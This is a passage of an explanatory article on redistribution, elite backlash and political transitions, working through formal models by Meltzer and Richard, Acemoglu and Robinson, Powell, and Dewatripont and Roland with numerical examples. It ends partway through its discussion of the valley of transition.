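# Gradual redistribution or sudden system change: political feasibility, elite backlash and the timing of AI-driven transitions

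## What are the two paths, and what counts as elite backlash?

Redistribution is any policy that moves income or property from richer to poorer people. A government can tax some people and pay benefits to others, or transfer assets such as farmland, houses or company shares. Most rich democracies redistribute on a large scale every year, using tax offices and benefit systems built over generations. Other societies have redistributed within a few years, after a revolution removed the people who owned most of the land and ran the state. Political scientists, economists and historians have long argued over which route narrows inequality more, and how much harm each does.

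The elite, the small group that holds a large share of a society's wealth, land or coercive power, have the most to lose. Coercive power means command over soldiers and police, so a general with modest savings can belong to the elite. Wealth is far more concentrated than income. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, found that the richest tenth of households own 52% of household wealth in the average member country and 79% in the United States. The tenth with the highest incomes receive only about a quarter of all income. The World Inequality Lab's 2026 report found that the top 1% hold more wealth than the bottom 90% combined in almost every region of the world.

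Members of an elite do not always act together. A landowner who sells grain wants its price to be high, while a manufacturer whose workers live on bread wants it to be low, and either may accept a tax that falls mainly on the other.

### How much changes, and how fast

Gradual reform redistributes in steps, through existing institutions, and leaves the basic political and property order in place. Sudden system change rapidly replaces the political order, the property order or both, usually by revolution. The two paths differ in both how much changes and how fast, and a large change is not always a fast one.

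Land reform, the transfer of farmland from large owners to tenants or labourers, is the clearest case of rapid change without revolution. A government may break up every large estate within three years, but there has been no revolution if the same ministries, courts and army remain and the new farmers own their plots under the same law as the old landlords did. A state could also replace the property order gradually, by buying up the country's major companies over forty years. A revolution can replace the rulers overnight while most property stays with its existing owners.

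If revolutions meet more violence than tax reforms do, the reason might be their speed or the amount they take from owners. A fair test would compare gradual and sudden measures that take similar amounts.

How much can change without a new system depends partly on what "system" means. *Crisis without Collapse* (Ova, 2026) models why capitalism has outlasted so many forecasts of its end. It counts a system as replaced only when something else permanently takes over from market prices in coordinating the economy. By that standard, a revolution that gives every estate to the peasants but leaves markets open does not replace the system. The broader definition above counts this as system change, and is more useful for studying elites because the landlords lose their land even if markets stay open.

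### Measuring inequality

Market income consists of wages, earnings from self-employment and income from capital, such as dividends and rent, before taxes and benefits. Disposable income is market income minus taxes plus cash benefits. Statisticians usually adjust both for household size because people who live together share costs like rent and heating, as Our World in Data's *Reduction in income inequality before and after tax* (2026) explains.

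The Gini coefficient is the usual measure of income inequality. It runs from 0, where everyone has the same income, to 1, where one person has all of it. One way to calculate it is to halve the average income gap between two people drawn at random and divide by the mean income.

Suppose a country has five inhabitants, with market incomes of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 100. The total is 200, the mean is 40, and the median, the income of the person in the middle, is 30. The incomes of two people drawn at random, where the same person can be drawn twice, differ by 32 on average. The Gini coefficient is half that difference divided by the mean, or 16/40 = 0.40.

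If the government now takes 30% of every income and shares the proceeds equally, it collects 60 and pays each person 12. Disposable incomes become 19, 26, 33, 40 and 82, and the Gini falls by exactly 30%, to 0.28. *Income Equality in the Nordic Countries* (Mogstad, Salvanes and Torsvik, 2025) points out that this holds generally, since cutting the Gini by 30% is equivalent to a 30% flat tax with the revenue shared out equally. The figures for real countries can be pictured the same way.

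The table below compares four of them. The 2019 figures are OECD data for whole populations, compiled in People's Policy Project's *Crunching the Numbers on Predistribution* (2025). The 2023 figures are also OECD data, taken from *Gini coefficients of income inequality* (2026), a table by JILPT, Japan's institute for labour policy research.

| Country | Gini of market income, 2019 | Gini of disposable income, 2019 | Reduction | Gini of disposable income, 2023 |
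|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.505 | 0.395 | 22% | 0.394 (provisional) |
| United Kingdom | 0.508 | 0.366 | 28% | 0.367 |
| Sweden | 0.429 | 0.277 | 35% | 0.289 |
| Finland | 0.512 | 0.273 | 47% | 0.269 |

The United States, the United Kingdom and Finland have almost the same inequality before taxes and transfers but very different levels afterwards. OECD's *Poverty and inequality* gives an average Gini coefficient across member countries of 0.46 before taxes and transfers and 0.32 after them in 2021, and the second figure had not changed since 2012. Ova likens redistribution to a dial that governments can turn a long way inside one economic system. The disposable incomes in the table support this, since all four countries are market democracies with private property.

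The market-income column can mislead because a pensioner who lives on a state pension has almost no market income, and so appears very poor before transfers. Mogstad and colleagues therefore looked only at people of working age. Among them, taxes and transfers accounted for about a third of the difference in inequality between the Nordic countries and the United States or Britain. The rest came from differences in market incomes, chiefly because Nordic unions and employers coordinate wages in a way that narrows the gaps in hourly pay. The People's Policy Project, a think tank that argues for a strong welfare state, replied that leaving out the old leaves out much of what a welfare state is for. When it included everyone, it attributed about three fifths of the gap with the United States to taxes and transfers.

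Both calculations are sound for the population they cover, but neither accounts for how people respond to policy, for example by saving less for old age where the state pension is generous. Still, the dispute shows that a country can become more equal through wage agreements, which the definition of redistribution leaves out because they move no money through the tax system and transfer no assets.

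The Gini measures how unevenly income is spread among people. The labour share is the part of national income paid to workers, and the rest is the capital share. If the richest of the five inhabitants earns 20 in wages and 80 from owning the local factory, while the others live entirely on wages, wages make up 120 of the total income of 200, so the labour share is 60%. Automation, the use of machines or software for tasks that people were previously paid to do, could lower the labour share, and with it the income that most people can earn without help from the state.

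### Why majorities do not take more

In the five-person country, a majority of three people have less than the mean income of 40. If they voted to tax all income at 100% and share it equally, each would end up with 40, and the person in the middle would gain 10. Mean income is also above the median in real countries, because a few very high incomes pull it up. Why, then, don't majorities in democracies tax the rich far more heavily?

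*A Rational Theory of the Size of Government* (Meltzer and Richard, 1981) is the standard starting point. It links the amount of redistribution to the gap between the mean income and the income of the decisive voter, the person whose choice settles the outcome. Under a dictatorship, that person is the dictator. Under majority rule where everyone can vote, it is the voter with the median income, because everyone poorer wants a higher tax, everyone richer wants a lower one, and neither side has a majority without the median voter. Extending the vote to poorer people lowers the decisive voter's income and should raise taxes.

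Meltzer and Richard saw that this simple version "explains too much", since nothing in it stops the median voter from levelling incomes completely. They answered that taxes discourage work. In their model, the government levies a flat tax on earnings and pays everyone the same lump sum. People differ in how productive they are and choose how many hours to work. Voters know that as the tax rises, people work less, some stop altogether, and there is less to share.

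The decisive voter's preferred tax rate t satisfies the condition

ȳ − y_d = −t × (dȳ/dt)

where ȳ is the mean income, y_d is the decisive voter's own income, and dȳ/dt is the change in mean income as the tax rate rises. The left side is what the voter gains from a slightly higher tax, because the lump sum grows with the mean income while the voter pays only on a below-average one. The right side is what the same voter loses as other people cut their hours and the revenue shrinks. The voter keeps raising the tax until the two are equal.

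Suppose that in the five-person country every ten points of tax lower each person's earnings by 4% of their original level. At a tax of 50%, earnings are 20% lower, so the mean has fallen from 40 to 32 and the median from 30 to 24, leaving a gap of 8. The mean falls at a rate of 16 per 100 points of tax, and multiplying that by the 50% tax rate also gives 8. The median voter therefore prefers a tax of 50%, well short of full equality. If people responded twice as strongly, the same calculation would give 25%.

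This account of restraint is coherent, but the model omits capital, which is a large gap. Meltzer and Richard acknowledge this, and note that a pensioner with property might vote for taxes on wages and against taxes on property. Their argument explains why voters might limit taxes on earnings. It gives much less reason for them to limit taxes on land or inherited shares, which make up much of what elites own.

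The evidence is also weak. The model predicts that governments redistribute more where mean income is further above the median. Meltzer and Richard (1983) reported support for this in their own test, but *Does the median voter model explain the size of government?*, which applied the model to the American states from 1979 to 1991, found little support. Luo, Pickering and Santos Monteiro (2017), in *Inequality and the Size of Government*, observe that data often contradict the prediction. The table above doesn't support it either, since Sweden has a much lower market Gini than the United States but reduces it by a larger proportion. The Gini is not the same as the ratio of mean to median, so this is a rough check, but a strong relationship should still show up in it.

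Something besides the fear of lost working hours must keep majorities from redistributing more. Voters may care more about other issues, or they may think high incomes are deserved. They may also want to take more but expect the owners to fight back.

### The scale of elite backlash

Elite backlash is action by elites to stop or reverse redistribution. Its forms are listed here roughly from the mildest to the most destructive.

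- Lobbying is the effort to persuade legislators and officials directly, often through paid specialists.
- Campaign money is spending to help friendly candidates win or to turn voters against a measure.
- Litigation is the use of the courts to delay a measure, narrow it or strike it down.
- Capital flight is the movement of money, firms or wealthy residents out of a jurisdiction to avoid a policy.
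- An investment strike is a fall in investment, coordinated or not, because owners expect a policy to lower their returns.
- A coup is an illegal seizure of the government by people already inside the state, usually with the help of army officers.
- Secession is the withdrawal of a region from the state, which puts its elite beyond the reach of the state's laws.
- Civil war is sustained fighting between organised armed groups within one country.

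The first three forms are ordinary democratic politics, and the opponents of the rich use them too. Coups and civil wars break the law and kill people, and secession has often led to war. The two economic forms in between are harder to classify. An owner who cancels a new factory because a tax has made it unprofitable may have no political aim, but if a thousand owners do the same, they can frighten a government into dropping the tax. It therefore makes sense to count investment strikes as backlash even when nobody organised them.

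Elites' responses depend on the resources they have, so they do not escalate one step at a time along this scale. Landowners have more reason than banks to stay and fight, because a bank can move its money abroad in an afternoon but land cannot be moved. A coup requires soldiers who will obey. A period without backlash does not prove that the wealthy have accepted a policy, because a government that expects capital flight may never propose the tax.

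Repression is the use of force, surveillance or imprisonment to prevent or defeat collective action, and it is available mainly to elites who control the state. A counterrevolution is an attempt to restore the old order after a revolution has taken power. Elites, in turn, face the threat of revolution, which is the chance, as they see it, that the poorer majority could overthrow them.

### What "politically feasible" means

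A redistributive measure is politically feasible if someone with the power to adopt it does so, it survives its opponents' efforts, and it still operates years later. This standard is stricter than the one people often use, which is whether a policy could win a vote, because many of the actions listed above can follow the vote.

If a parliament passes a wealth tax and a court annuls it months later, the tax meets only the first test. If the tax stays in law for decades but successive governments exempt so many assets that it raises almost nothing, it survives in name but fails the third test. A land reform can fail in the same way if the new farmers cannot get credit and sell their plots back to the old owners.

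"Years later" has no natural cut-off. A sensible minimum is that a reform outlasts the government that introduced it, since a change of government is often opponents' best chance to repeal it. For a revolution, the nearest equivalent is that its changes outlast its first leaders. Many bargains run into a commitment problem at this third test, in which a deal fails because one side will later have the power and the motive to break its promise.

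A policy can be feasible in this sense and still achieve little. A very small tax on very large fortunes might easily pass all three tests and leave the Gini coefficient unchanged. Comparing gradual reform with sudden system change therefore requires looking at how much each changed inequality, as well as whether the change lasted.

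## Why would an elite give up money or power without being overthrown?

Meltzer and Richard's model predicts how heavily a poorer majority would tax once it can vote, but doesn't explain why a richer minority would let it vote. Several European elites extended the right to vote in the nineteenth century. The British Parliament did so in 1832, 1867 and 1884, and each time the men who passed the law gave up part of their own power.

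The best-known explanation comes from *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000), which argues that elites gave the poor the vote because they feared revolution and because the poor would not have trusted an offer of money alone. The paper models this as a game between a rich elite that initially holds power and a poor majority.

### A threat that comes and goes

In each year of the game, both sides first learn whether a revolution is possible. It is possible only in years of threat, perhaps after a lost war or during a slump, when the poor could seize the country's capital, though the upheaval would destroy part of it. The elite then either gives the poor the vote or keeps power and sets a tax, sharing the revenue equally among everyone. After seeing this choice, the poor decide whether to revolt. If they have the vote, they set the tax themselves, at the highest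 rate possible before people move into untaxed work at home and the revenue vanishes.

An elite would lose everything in a revolution, so in a year when one threatens, it will give up a great deal to prevent it. In a calm year it has no reason to give up anything, and the poor know this. The elite therefore has a commitment problem. It can transfer money this year, but the poor will believe a promise of transfers next year only to the extent that they expect the elite to be threatened again.

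Suppose a poor household's income is 1 a year without transfers, 1.6 with them and 1.4 after a revolution. The household values a given income next year at 0.9 times the same income this year, the year after at 0.81 times, and so on. An income of 1 every year is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 in total, and an income of 1.4 every year is worth 14. A household that expects no transfers will therefore revolt when it can.

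Now suppose the elite pays transfers only in years of threat, and let q be the chance of a threat in any later year. The household gets 1.6 now. In each later year it can count on 1, plus a further 0.6 with probability q. All the later years together weigh nine times as much as the present one, so the offer is worth

1.6 + 9 × (1 + 0.6q) = 10.6 + 5.4q.

The offer is worth at least 14, the value of revolution, only if q, the yearly chance of a threat, is at least 0.63. If threats come one year in five, the offer is worth about 11.7 and the household prefers revolution. Under democracy the household receives 1.6 every year, which is worth 16, so it does not revolt.

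The household's income this year is 1.6 in both cases. The elite could therefore pay the poor as much as the poor would vote themselves under democracy and still face a revolution, because the poor care about who will set the tax next year. Acemoglu and Robinson (2006) centre their book *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy* on this point. They argue that political institutions determine who will hold power in future as well as who gains from policy today.

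This argument implies, surprisingly, that a frequent threat of revolution makes democracy less likely. An elite that expects to be threatened most years will have to keep paying transfers, so the poor can trust that the transfers will continue. Acemoglu and Robinson use this to explain nineteenth-century Germany, which had the largest left-wing party in Europe. Its rulers introduced social insurance but left real power with a Prussian oligarchy, while Britain and France, whose labour movements were weaker, extended the vote. The explanation fits these cases, but Acemoglu and Robinson infer how often the threat arose from how well German workers were organised, so the comparison is not an independent test.

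### How much the result depends on its assumptions

In the model, every attempted revolution succeeds, and the poor act together because revolutionaries can deny the spoils to anyone who doesn't take part. Real revolts often fail, and each person has reason to let others take the risk. If a revolt succeeds seven times in ten and a failed one leaves the household with 1 a year permanently, revolt is worth 12.8, and temporary transfers are enough to prevent it once q reaches 0.41. A weaker threat of revolt therefore makes it easier for an elite to prevent one with transfers and keep its power.

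The elite also benefits if the poor remember how it behaved. In an appendix to the 2000 paper, the poor can react to past conduct. An elite that stops paying in a calm year knows it will have to give up power at the next threat, so it has a reason to keep paying. Temporary concessions can therefore prevent revolution at lower values of q, although below some new cutoff only extending the vote can prevent it.

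The figure of 0.63 applies when households expect nothing better than more transfers at every later threat. If they were sure that the elite would extend the vote next time, they would accept one year's transfers now at a q of only about 0.15. Between these two values, an elite may be able to delay democracy for a while, but only as long as the poor believe that it is coming. *Why did the West Extend the Franchise? A Correction* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2018) revised the formal statement of the result, and *Democratization as a Continuous Choice* (2020) is a comment on that revision. The single cutoff is best read as an illustration of the mechanism.

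The model also draws each year's threat independently of the last, whereas real unrest can persist. Ova estimates that a revolutionary window, the period after a sharp fall in living standards when people are willing to revolt, lasts roughly four to nine years. This estimate is a calibration that combines survey estimates of how quickly people get used to a lower income with an assumed size of shock, and is not based on the length of any actual revolutionary period.

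Historians and economists still dispute whether fear of revolution led the British elite to extend the vote. Acemoglu and Robinson quote Earl Grey, the prime minister who carried the 1832 reform, on the need to prevent "revolution". Osborne (2024), in *Comment on a passage in "Why did the West extend the franchise?"*, uses the parliamentary record to argue that Grey meant a wholesale change in the electoral system, not a popular revolt. Lizzeri and Persico, in *Why did the elites extend the suffrage?*, accept that a latent threat of violence helped, but question whether it was serious enough to persuade the elite by itself.

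### Why a majority cannot promise low taxes

The 2000 paper assumes that an elite can never take the vote back. *A Theory of Political Transitions* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2001) drops that assumption and lets the elite mount a coup. In this version a coup always succeeds, but the disorder destroys part of everyone's income that year. A coup therefore costs least in a recession, when there is less income to lose.

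If an elite household in a new democracy gives next year's income the same weight of 0.9, permanently ending a net tax of 0.6 a year is worth 6 to it, and ending a tax of 0.4 is worth 4. A coup that costs the household 5 is worthwhile only under the higher tax, so a majority that wants to keep its democracy should hold the tax below 0.5.

The majority may struggle to convince the elite that it will keep the tax low. Suppose a coup is possible only this year, during a recession, and the majority suspends the tax entirely until the danger has passed. The elite household expects the tax to return to 0.6 next year, and escaping it from then on is worth 0.9 × 6 = 5.4. That is still more than the coup's cost of 5, so the coup goes ahead. Both sides would have been better off with a permanent tax of 0.4, but the majority cannot commit to one, just as the elite cannot commit to continuing its temporary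 transfers.

If a coup cost 5.7, cutting the tax rate to 0.3 for one year would be just enough to prevent it. Acemoglu and Robinson call such a democracy semi-consolidated because it survives but redistributes less than voters want. If a coup cost more than 6, the elite would not attempt one, and the majority could tax as it liked.

Buying the elite out runs into the same obstacle. Reformers might offer to compensate the elite for leaving peacefully, but the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Scientific Background to the Sveriges Riksbank Prize in Economic Sciences* (2024) points out that reformers have no incentive to pay once the elite has given up power. Fearon and Francois (2026), in *A Theory of Elite-Initiated Democratization, Illustrated With the Case of Myanmar*, argue that formal constitutional vetoes do not protect an old elite well enough either. In their account, rulers who begin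 a transition themselves are agreeing to share power while keeping actual control. Such a deal may reassure the elite, but an elite with enough control to protect its wealth can probably also block the transfers that the poor hoped to get from the vote.

### How inequality works in both directions

Inequality makes revolution more attractive to the poor and democracy more expensive for the rich. In the 2001 model, a very unequal society may therefore alternate between democracy and elite rule. The elite has to concede the vote in one crisis, the new majority taxes heavily, and the elite takes power back in the next crisis. Acemoglu and Robinson had Latin America in mind, especially Argentina, which moved in and out of democracy between 1912 and 1983.

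They also note that repression changes the relationship between inequality and regime change. The table illustrates this with the first example, whose figures fit a country where mean income is 2.5, nine in ten households are poor, taxes cannot exceed 40% and a revolution destroys about half of the capital. It varies only how income is divided. It assumes that the chance of a threat is 0.5 in any later year, and that an elite relying on repression must maintain a force that costs each elite household 5.5 every year.

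| Poor household's own income | Elite household's own income | Lowest q at which temporary transfers are enough | Elite household's yearly loss under democracy | What the elite does when q is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 14.2 | 0.32 | 4.7 | Pays transfers in years of threat |
| 1.0 | 16.0 | 0.63 | 5.4 | Extends the vote, perhaps after a delay |
| 0.9 | 16.9 | 0.76 | 5.8 | Uses repression |

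In the most equal of these countries, the poor live fairly well and would risk losing that in a revolution, so occasional transfers satisfy them. In the most unequal, democracy would cost the elite more than repression, so only the middle country becomes a democracy. Although the exact figures are arbitrary, the pattern is not. When repression is possible, rising inequality can first lead to democracy and then prevent it. At still greater inequality, even democracy would not satisfy the poor. If their own income were 0.6, they would get 1.36 a year under democracy and 1.4 after a revolution.

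By the same arithmetic, the elite could instead hand over property. If landlords transferred enough farmland to raise each poor household's own income to 1.4, the poor would gain nothing from a revolution. Each elite household would permanently lose 3.6 a year, which is less than the 5.4 it would lose under democracy. This concession is also more credible to the poor, because taking back a farm is harder than cancelling a payment.

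Acemoglu and Robinson give the examples of South Korea, which redistributed half of its farmland in its 1949 reform, and Taiwan, which redistributed about a quarter between 1949 and 1953. Both governments feared at the time that communism would spread from China, and neither country became a democracy until much later. Property transfers can also protect an existing democracy, since voters in a more equal society choose lower taxes and the rich have less reason to plot a coup. But owners who see a radical reform coming may stage a coup before it is complete, which is how Acemoglu and Robinson interpret the fall of elected governments in Guatemala, Brazil and Chile.

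### What the elite owns

The political scientist Carles Boix argued in *Democracy and Redistribution* (2003) that an elite's willingness to give up power depends on whether its assets can leave the country. Land and mines cannot, but money can, and so can people whose skills are in demand elsewhere. Voters know this and tax mobile wealth more lightly, so its owners have less to fear from majority rule.

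Suppose that in the middle country of the table, capital would flee from any tax above 20%. An elite household with mobile capital would then lose 2.7 a year under democracy instead of 5.4. If repression cost 4 a year, a landed elite would pay for it, while an elite of bankers and merchants would accept elections. In Boix's theory, the possibility of capital flight can therefore make democracy acceptable to the rich, because the threat to leave limits taxes in a way that a promise of low taxes could not.

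Mobile wealth makes the rich less afraid of elections, but it can also weaken the offer of a vote as a way to prevent revolution, because democracy can then deliver less to the poor. Acemoglu and Robinson stress this problem in their 2000 paper, although their ceiling on taxes comes from untaxed work at home rather than capital flight. With taxes capped at 20%, the poor household would get only 1.3 a year under democracy, so revolution at 1.4 would look better. But capital that can escape a tax collector can usually escape revolutionaries too, leaving them less to seize. Whether mobile wealth makes a peaceful settlement more likely therefore depends on how much would be left in the country after a revolution.

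### Fear of the state instead of the poor

In *Inequality and Democratization* (2014), the political scientists Ben Ansell and David Samuels reject the premise that all these models share, arguing that fear of the poor has had little to do with the origins of democracy. In their account, the main conflict is between an old elite that controls the state and newer groups that have grown rich through trade and industry. Manufacturers without political rights have to worry about arbitrary taxes, seizure of property and laws written for landowners, so they demand an elected parliament to restrain the state. The poor majority finds it hard to organise and plays a small part.

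The evidence for Meltzer and Richard's model is weak, which gives this view some support. If a wealthy group had less to fear from voters, it may reasonably have seen the existing rulers as the greater danger. Ansell and Samuels can also explain why many early reforms gave the vote only to people with property.

In 2000, Acemoglu and Robinson considered a related idea, that the middle class brings poorer voters into politics to strengthen its own side. They rejected it for Britain because few middle-class politicians wanted workers to vote. Lord Elcho, an opponent of reform, warned in the 1860s that democracy meant "enabling the poor to tax the rich". This opposition is good evidence that some of the British elite feared redistribution, and it counts against any theory in which the middle class welcomed working-class voters. It is weaker evidence against Ansell and Samuels, who argue that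 rising groups want political rights for themselves. Their account fits the reform of 1832, which mainly benefited the middle classes and left most of the population without a vote. The reform of 1867 is harder for their account to explain, because it made working-class voters the majority in every urban constituency.

### What the theories predict about inequality

The theories all predict obstacles to democracy in a country where a few families own most of the land. Boix expects the landlords to resist democracy because they cannot move their wealth to avoid taxes. Ansell and Samuels expect the same result because concentrated landownership makes the old elite strong. In the Acemoglu-Robinson model, such a country either remains under repression or has a democracy vulnerable to coups. Evidence that landlords obstruct democracy therefore does little to help us choose between the theories.

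These theories make different predictions for a country where land is fairly evenly spread but new industries are making incomes more unequal. Ansell and Samuels expect pressure for democracy to grow, because the people getting richer lack political power. For Boix, greater inequality makes the rich more afraid of voters, but industrial wealth is easier to move than land, which reduces that fear, so the net effect is unclear. The Acemoglu-Robinson model predicts democracy if inequality rises moderately and repression if it rises further, and it also requires a threat from below at the time of the change. If such regimes opened up when the poor were quiet, that would favor Ansell and Samuels.

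The timing of unrest is better evidence of why Britain's elite accepted reform than the level of inequality. By the estimates that Acemoglu and Robinson cite, the Gini coefficient for income in England and Wales rose from 0.400 in 1823 to 0.627 in 1871, then fell to 0.443 by 1901. Such nineteenth-century figures are unreliable, and other scholars have disputed the pattern. Even if the figures are accurate, we would expect inequality to rise before the reforms both if the poor were becoming more dangerous and if manufacturers were becoming richer.

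All of these theories also assume that the people in power understood the effects of their decisions. *Democracy by Mistake* (2020), which examines every democratisation since 1800, found that deliberate choice may help explain up to about a third of them. In more than two thirds, the evidence suggests that rulers were trying to prevent democracy and made errors that weakened their hold on power. Rational concession may therefore explain why some elites gave way but leave most transitions unexplained.

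## Does the speed of change affect the risk of violence?

In Acemoglu and Robinson's models, each side turns to force when it has a temporary advantage, which the poor have in a year of threat and the elite have in a recession. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, showed that the same mechanism causes fighting in models of long civil wars and of preventive war, in which a state attacks a rival before the rival grows stronger. In all of these models, fighting breaks out when power is about to shift too far and too quickly.

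Powell argues that because fighting destroys things the two sides could have shared, some peaceful settlement would always leave both better off. This holds even if they want something indivisible, because they could draw lots at the odds they would face in a war and avoid the destruction. If both sides know each other's strength and still fight, the likely reason is a commitment problem.

### Why a declining elite might fight now

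Suppose an elite owns property that pays it 10 a year. If it again weights next year's income at 0.9, the property is worth 100. The elite could fight now to remove the threat to its property for good. It would win with probability 0.8, lose everything otherwise, and bear a cost of 15 either way, so fighting is worth 0.8 × 100 − 15 = 65.

If the elite waits, the best it can do this year is keep the full 10. Next year its chance of winning will be p, and the majority will leave it only what it could then get by fighting, which is 100p − 15. Waiting is therefore worth at most

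10 + 0.9 × (100p − 15).

Waiting is worth 65.8 to the elite if p falls to 0.77, so it waits, but only 64 if p falls to 0.75, so it fights. The tipping point is about 0.76, so a fall in p of four percentage points in one year is enough to start a fight. The majority might want to prevent a fight by promising the elite a larger share next year, but by then the majority will be strong enough to break the promise.

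A much larger loss of power need not lead to fighting if it is spread over many years. Suppose the elite's chance of winning fell by three percentage points a year. The majority could keep the peace by letting the elite keep 9.2 of its 10 units of income in the first year, 6.2 after ten years and 3.2 after twenty. The elite would lose two thirds of its income, but fighting would not leave it better off in any year.

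A concession can itself shift power. Powell discusses a model by the political scientist James Fearon in which two states bargain over territory, and each piece that one hands over makes the other stronger. As long as small concessions cause only small shifts in power, the two never fight. They may fight over a mountain pass, because whoever holds it immediately gains a large military advantage. If a war would destroy a fifth of what is at stake, Powell's calculation implies that the pass must change the chance of winning by at least 25 percentage points to make war certain.

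In domestic politics, the closest equivalent to the pass is control of the army and police. Generals keep their posts when inheritance tax rises, but they may lose them within a week under a new constitution. The model therefore implies that an elite has more reason to fight a sudden loss of coercive power than a sudden loss of income, although a large enough transfer of wealth could cause both.

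### What the example assumes

The most important assumption is that the slow pace can be guaranteed. An elite that expects p to be 0.77 next year will wait. But if it sees a one-in-ten chance that p will drop to 0.60 instead, waiting is worth only 64.3, so it fights. A moderate government may intend to move slowly but lose the next election to a radical one. Power can also shift for reasons reformers don't control, such as economic growth or the pace of AI progress.

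The example also assumes that the majority will demand as much as it can next year. If a fight would cost the majority 15 as well, and it demanded only what it could win by fighting after that cost, the elite would keep 100p + 15. It would then fight now only if p were going to fall below about 0.46. Powell's general condition corresponds to this threshold because it allows for the most generous promise that the rising side could be relied on to keep. The four-point tipping point is much lower because it applies to an elite that expects no restraint.

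Keeping the peace costs nothing in the example, but real elites may have to pay for guards and soldiers. If the elite had to spend 1 on them this year, waiting with p at 0.77 would be worth 64.8, and the elite would fight. Powell notes that President Eisenhower wrote in 1953 that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States to war. A long transition could be dangerous for the same reason.

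The model does not easily explain why the side gaining power would use violence, because that side should wait and grow stronger. Monteiro and Debs object in *An Economic Theory of War* (2018) that Germany and Japan were rising powers when they went to war in the Second World War. A popular movement might likewise take up arms just as its prospects are improving.

### The case for moving fast

A slow reform gives its opponents time to organise. In *Political Order in Changing Societies* (1968), the political scientist Samuel Huntington compared two strategies for reformers. Those using a "blitzkrieg" strategy announce all their goals and push for as many as they can, while those using a "Fabian" strategy hide their larger aims and pursue one change at a time. He recommended combining the two by keeping the issues separate but settling each one before its opponents can mobilise.

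His examples of failure are Joseph II, who ruled the Habsburg lands in the 1780s, and the Guangxu Emperor, who tried to remake the Chinese state in 1898. Both pursued reform in so many areas that almost everyone with a stake in the old order turned against them.

Mustafa Kemal, the founder of the Turkish republic, was more careful. While fighting for a national state, he attacked the sultan's ministers but professed loyalty to the sultan. After winning, he had the national assembly abolish the sultanate in November 1922 but keep the caliphate, the religious office the sultan had also held. Early in 1924 he privately persuaded government leaders and newspaper editors to support abolishing the caliphate too. He put the proposal to the assembly on 1 March, and it became law on 3 March.

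Huntington found the same tactic in Pakistan, where Ayub Khan's government enacted a land reform in 1958, five days after a commission reported on it. He also cited research finding that racial desegregation in the United States often went best where officials acted abruptly and firmly. Long preparation did not make opponents more willing to accept the change, and could give them time to build resistance.

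This advice is plausible, but Huntington chose the cases to illustrate it, and Kemal had just won a war, a rare advantage. Turkey is also weak evidence about redistribution, because Kemal kept economic change out of his religious reforms to avoid stirring up the peasants.

Under Powell's model, surprise might prevent violence now but make it more likely later. An elite fights between foreseeing a loss of power and suffering it. If its chance of winning has already dropped to 0.60, fighting is worth only 45, and the majority can keep the peace by offering it that much. Speed is therefore safest when the reform is complete before its opponents can react. But a reformer known to hide his aims cannot easily reassure an elite that the next step will be small, so each surprise may make the next reform more dangerous.

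Slow reform might also provoke the people it is meant to help. The French historian Alexis de Tocqueville argued in the 1850s that a bad government is usually in most danger when it begins to reform. Holmes writes in *Treasures of Hate and Envy* that Western commentators on the end of communism quoted this remark more often than any other. Tocqueville reasoned that people put up with hardship while it seems inevitable, but find it unbearable once they can imagine escaping it.

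His main evidence was that France had grown rapidly richer in the two decades before 1789. Around Paris, officials had already ended forced labour on the roads and made the main direct tax fairer, yet the region became a centre of the revolution. Resistance was fiercest in the west, where the old institutions had changed least. The comparison is suggestive, but Paris was also the seat of national politics, which could explain much of the difference.

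Tocqueville's account does not clearly favour speed either. In 1776 the king abolished forced road labour in most of France, declaring that the poor were building roads for the benefit of landowners. Within months the government brought it back. It had told the poor that they were being wronged and then continued to wrong them. A slower government that kept its promises would have avoided this.

### Why voters might prefer small steps

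Reformers rarely know whether a large change will work. Dewatripont and Roland (1995), in *The Design of Reform Packages under Uncertainty*, modelled this problem for Eastern Europe after communism and found that gradual reforms may be easier to start.

Suppose voters think a reform is equally likely to leave them 10 better off or 12 worse off. If they must accept all of it permanently, it is worth −1 on average, so they reject it. Now suppose they could try a first step that would reveal the outcome, then cancel the rest if the outcome were bad. The first step would leave them 2 worse off either way, but an even chance of gaining 10 is worth 5 on average. The trial is therefore worth 5 − 2 = 3, so they accept it.

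The drawback of reversible steps is that opponents can reverse them too. Dewatripont and Roland therefore recommend starting with measures that create supporters for the later ones. In an earlier version of the paper, they add that gradual reform may encourage investment, which then makes the reform harder to undo. *The Role of Political Constraints in Transition Strategies* points out that advocates of rapid reform also want to make it irreversible, but hope to do so by leaving the next government too little room to reverse it.

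Fernandez and Rodrik (1991) show in *Resistance to Reform* that people may vote against a reform that would benefit most of them. In a version of their example with 100 voters, 40 work in an industry that a reform would help and 60 in one that it would hurt. Of those 60, 20 would move to the growing industry and end up better off. The reform would therefore benefit 60 people, who would gain 0.2 each, and harm 40, who would lose 0.2 each.

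If everyone knew whether they would gain or lose, the reform would pass by 60 votes to 40. But the 60 workers in the shrinking industry don't know which 20 of them will gain. Each has a one-in-three chance of gaining 0.2 and a two-in-three chance of losing the same amount, an expected loss of 0.067. All 60 therefore vote no, even though they are rational and not unusually afraid of risk.

Uncertainty can also lead voters to pass a reform that harms most of them, but they will discover their losses once it takes effect and can repeal it. If they reject a good reform, they never find out who would have gained. Over time, this difference favours the status quo. Fernandez and Rodrik cite trade liberalisation in Taiwan, South Korea, Chile and Turkey, where authoritarian governments imposed it despite the objections of business owners who later became its strongest defenders.

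A small trial might solve the problem by showing people where they would end up, but only if it is large enough to reveal the winners. A comment on the model, also titled *Resistance to Reform* (2004), gives some support for a bold start. Once a reform is under way, people move into the activities that benefit from it, and may then vote to keep a policy they would have rejected even with full information.

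### The valley of transition

Voters may also reject a better system because their incomes would fall on the way to it. The political scientist Adam Przeworski called this temporary fall the "valley of transition" in 1985. He was asking why workers in democracies had not voted for socialism, even if they would eventually be better off under it.

Przeworski (1986), in *Material Interests, Class Compromise and Socialism*, argues that incomes would start to fall before a socialist government had nationalised anything, because owners who expected the socialists to win would stop investing and move their money abroad. He quotes an Italian industrialist who said before the 1976 election that "our money is already in Switzerland". The economist Oskar Lange had recommended nationalising many companies at once and giving the rest firm guarantees, but even he expected a financial panic before the vote.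 After the takeover, workers and officials would still need years to learn to run the economy.

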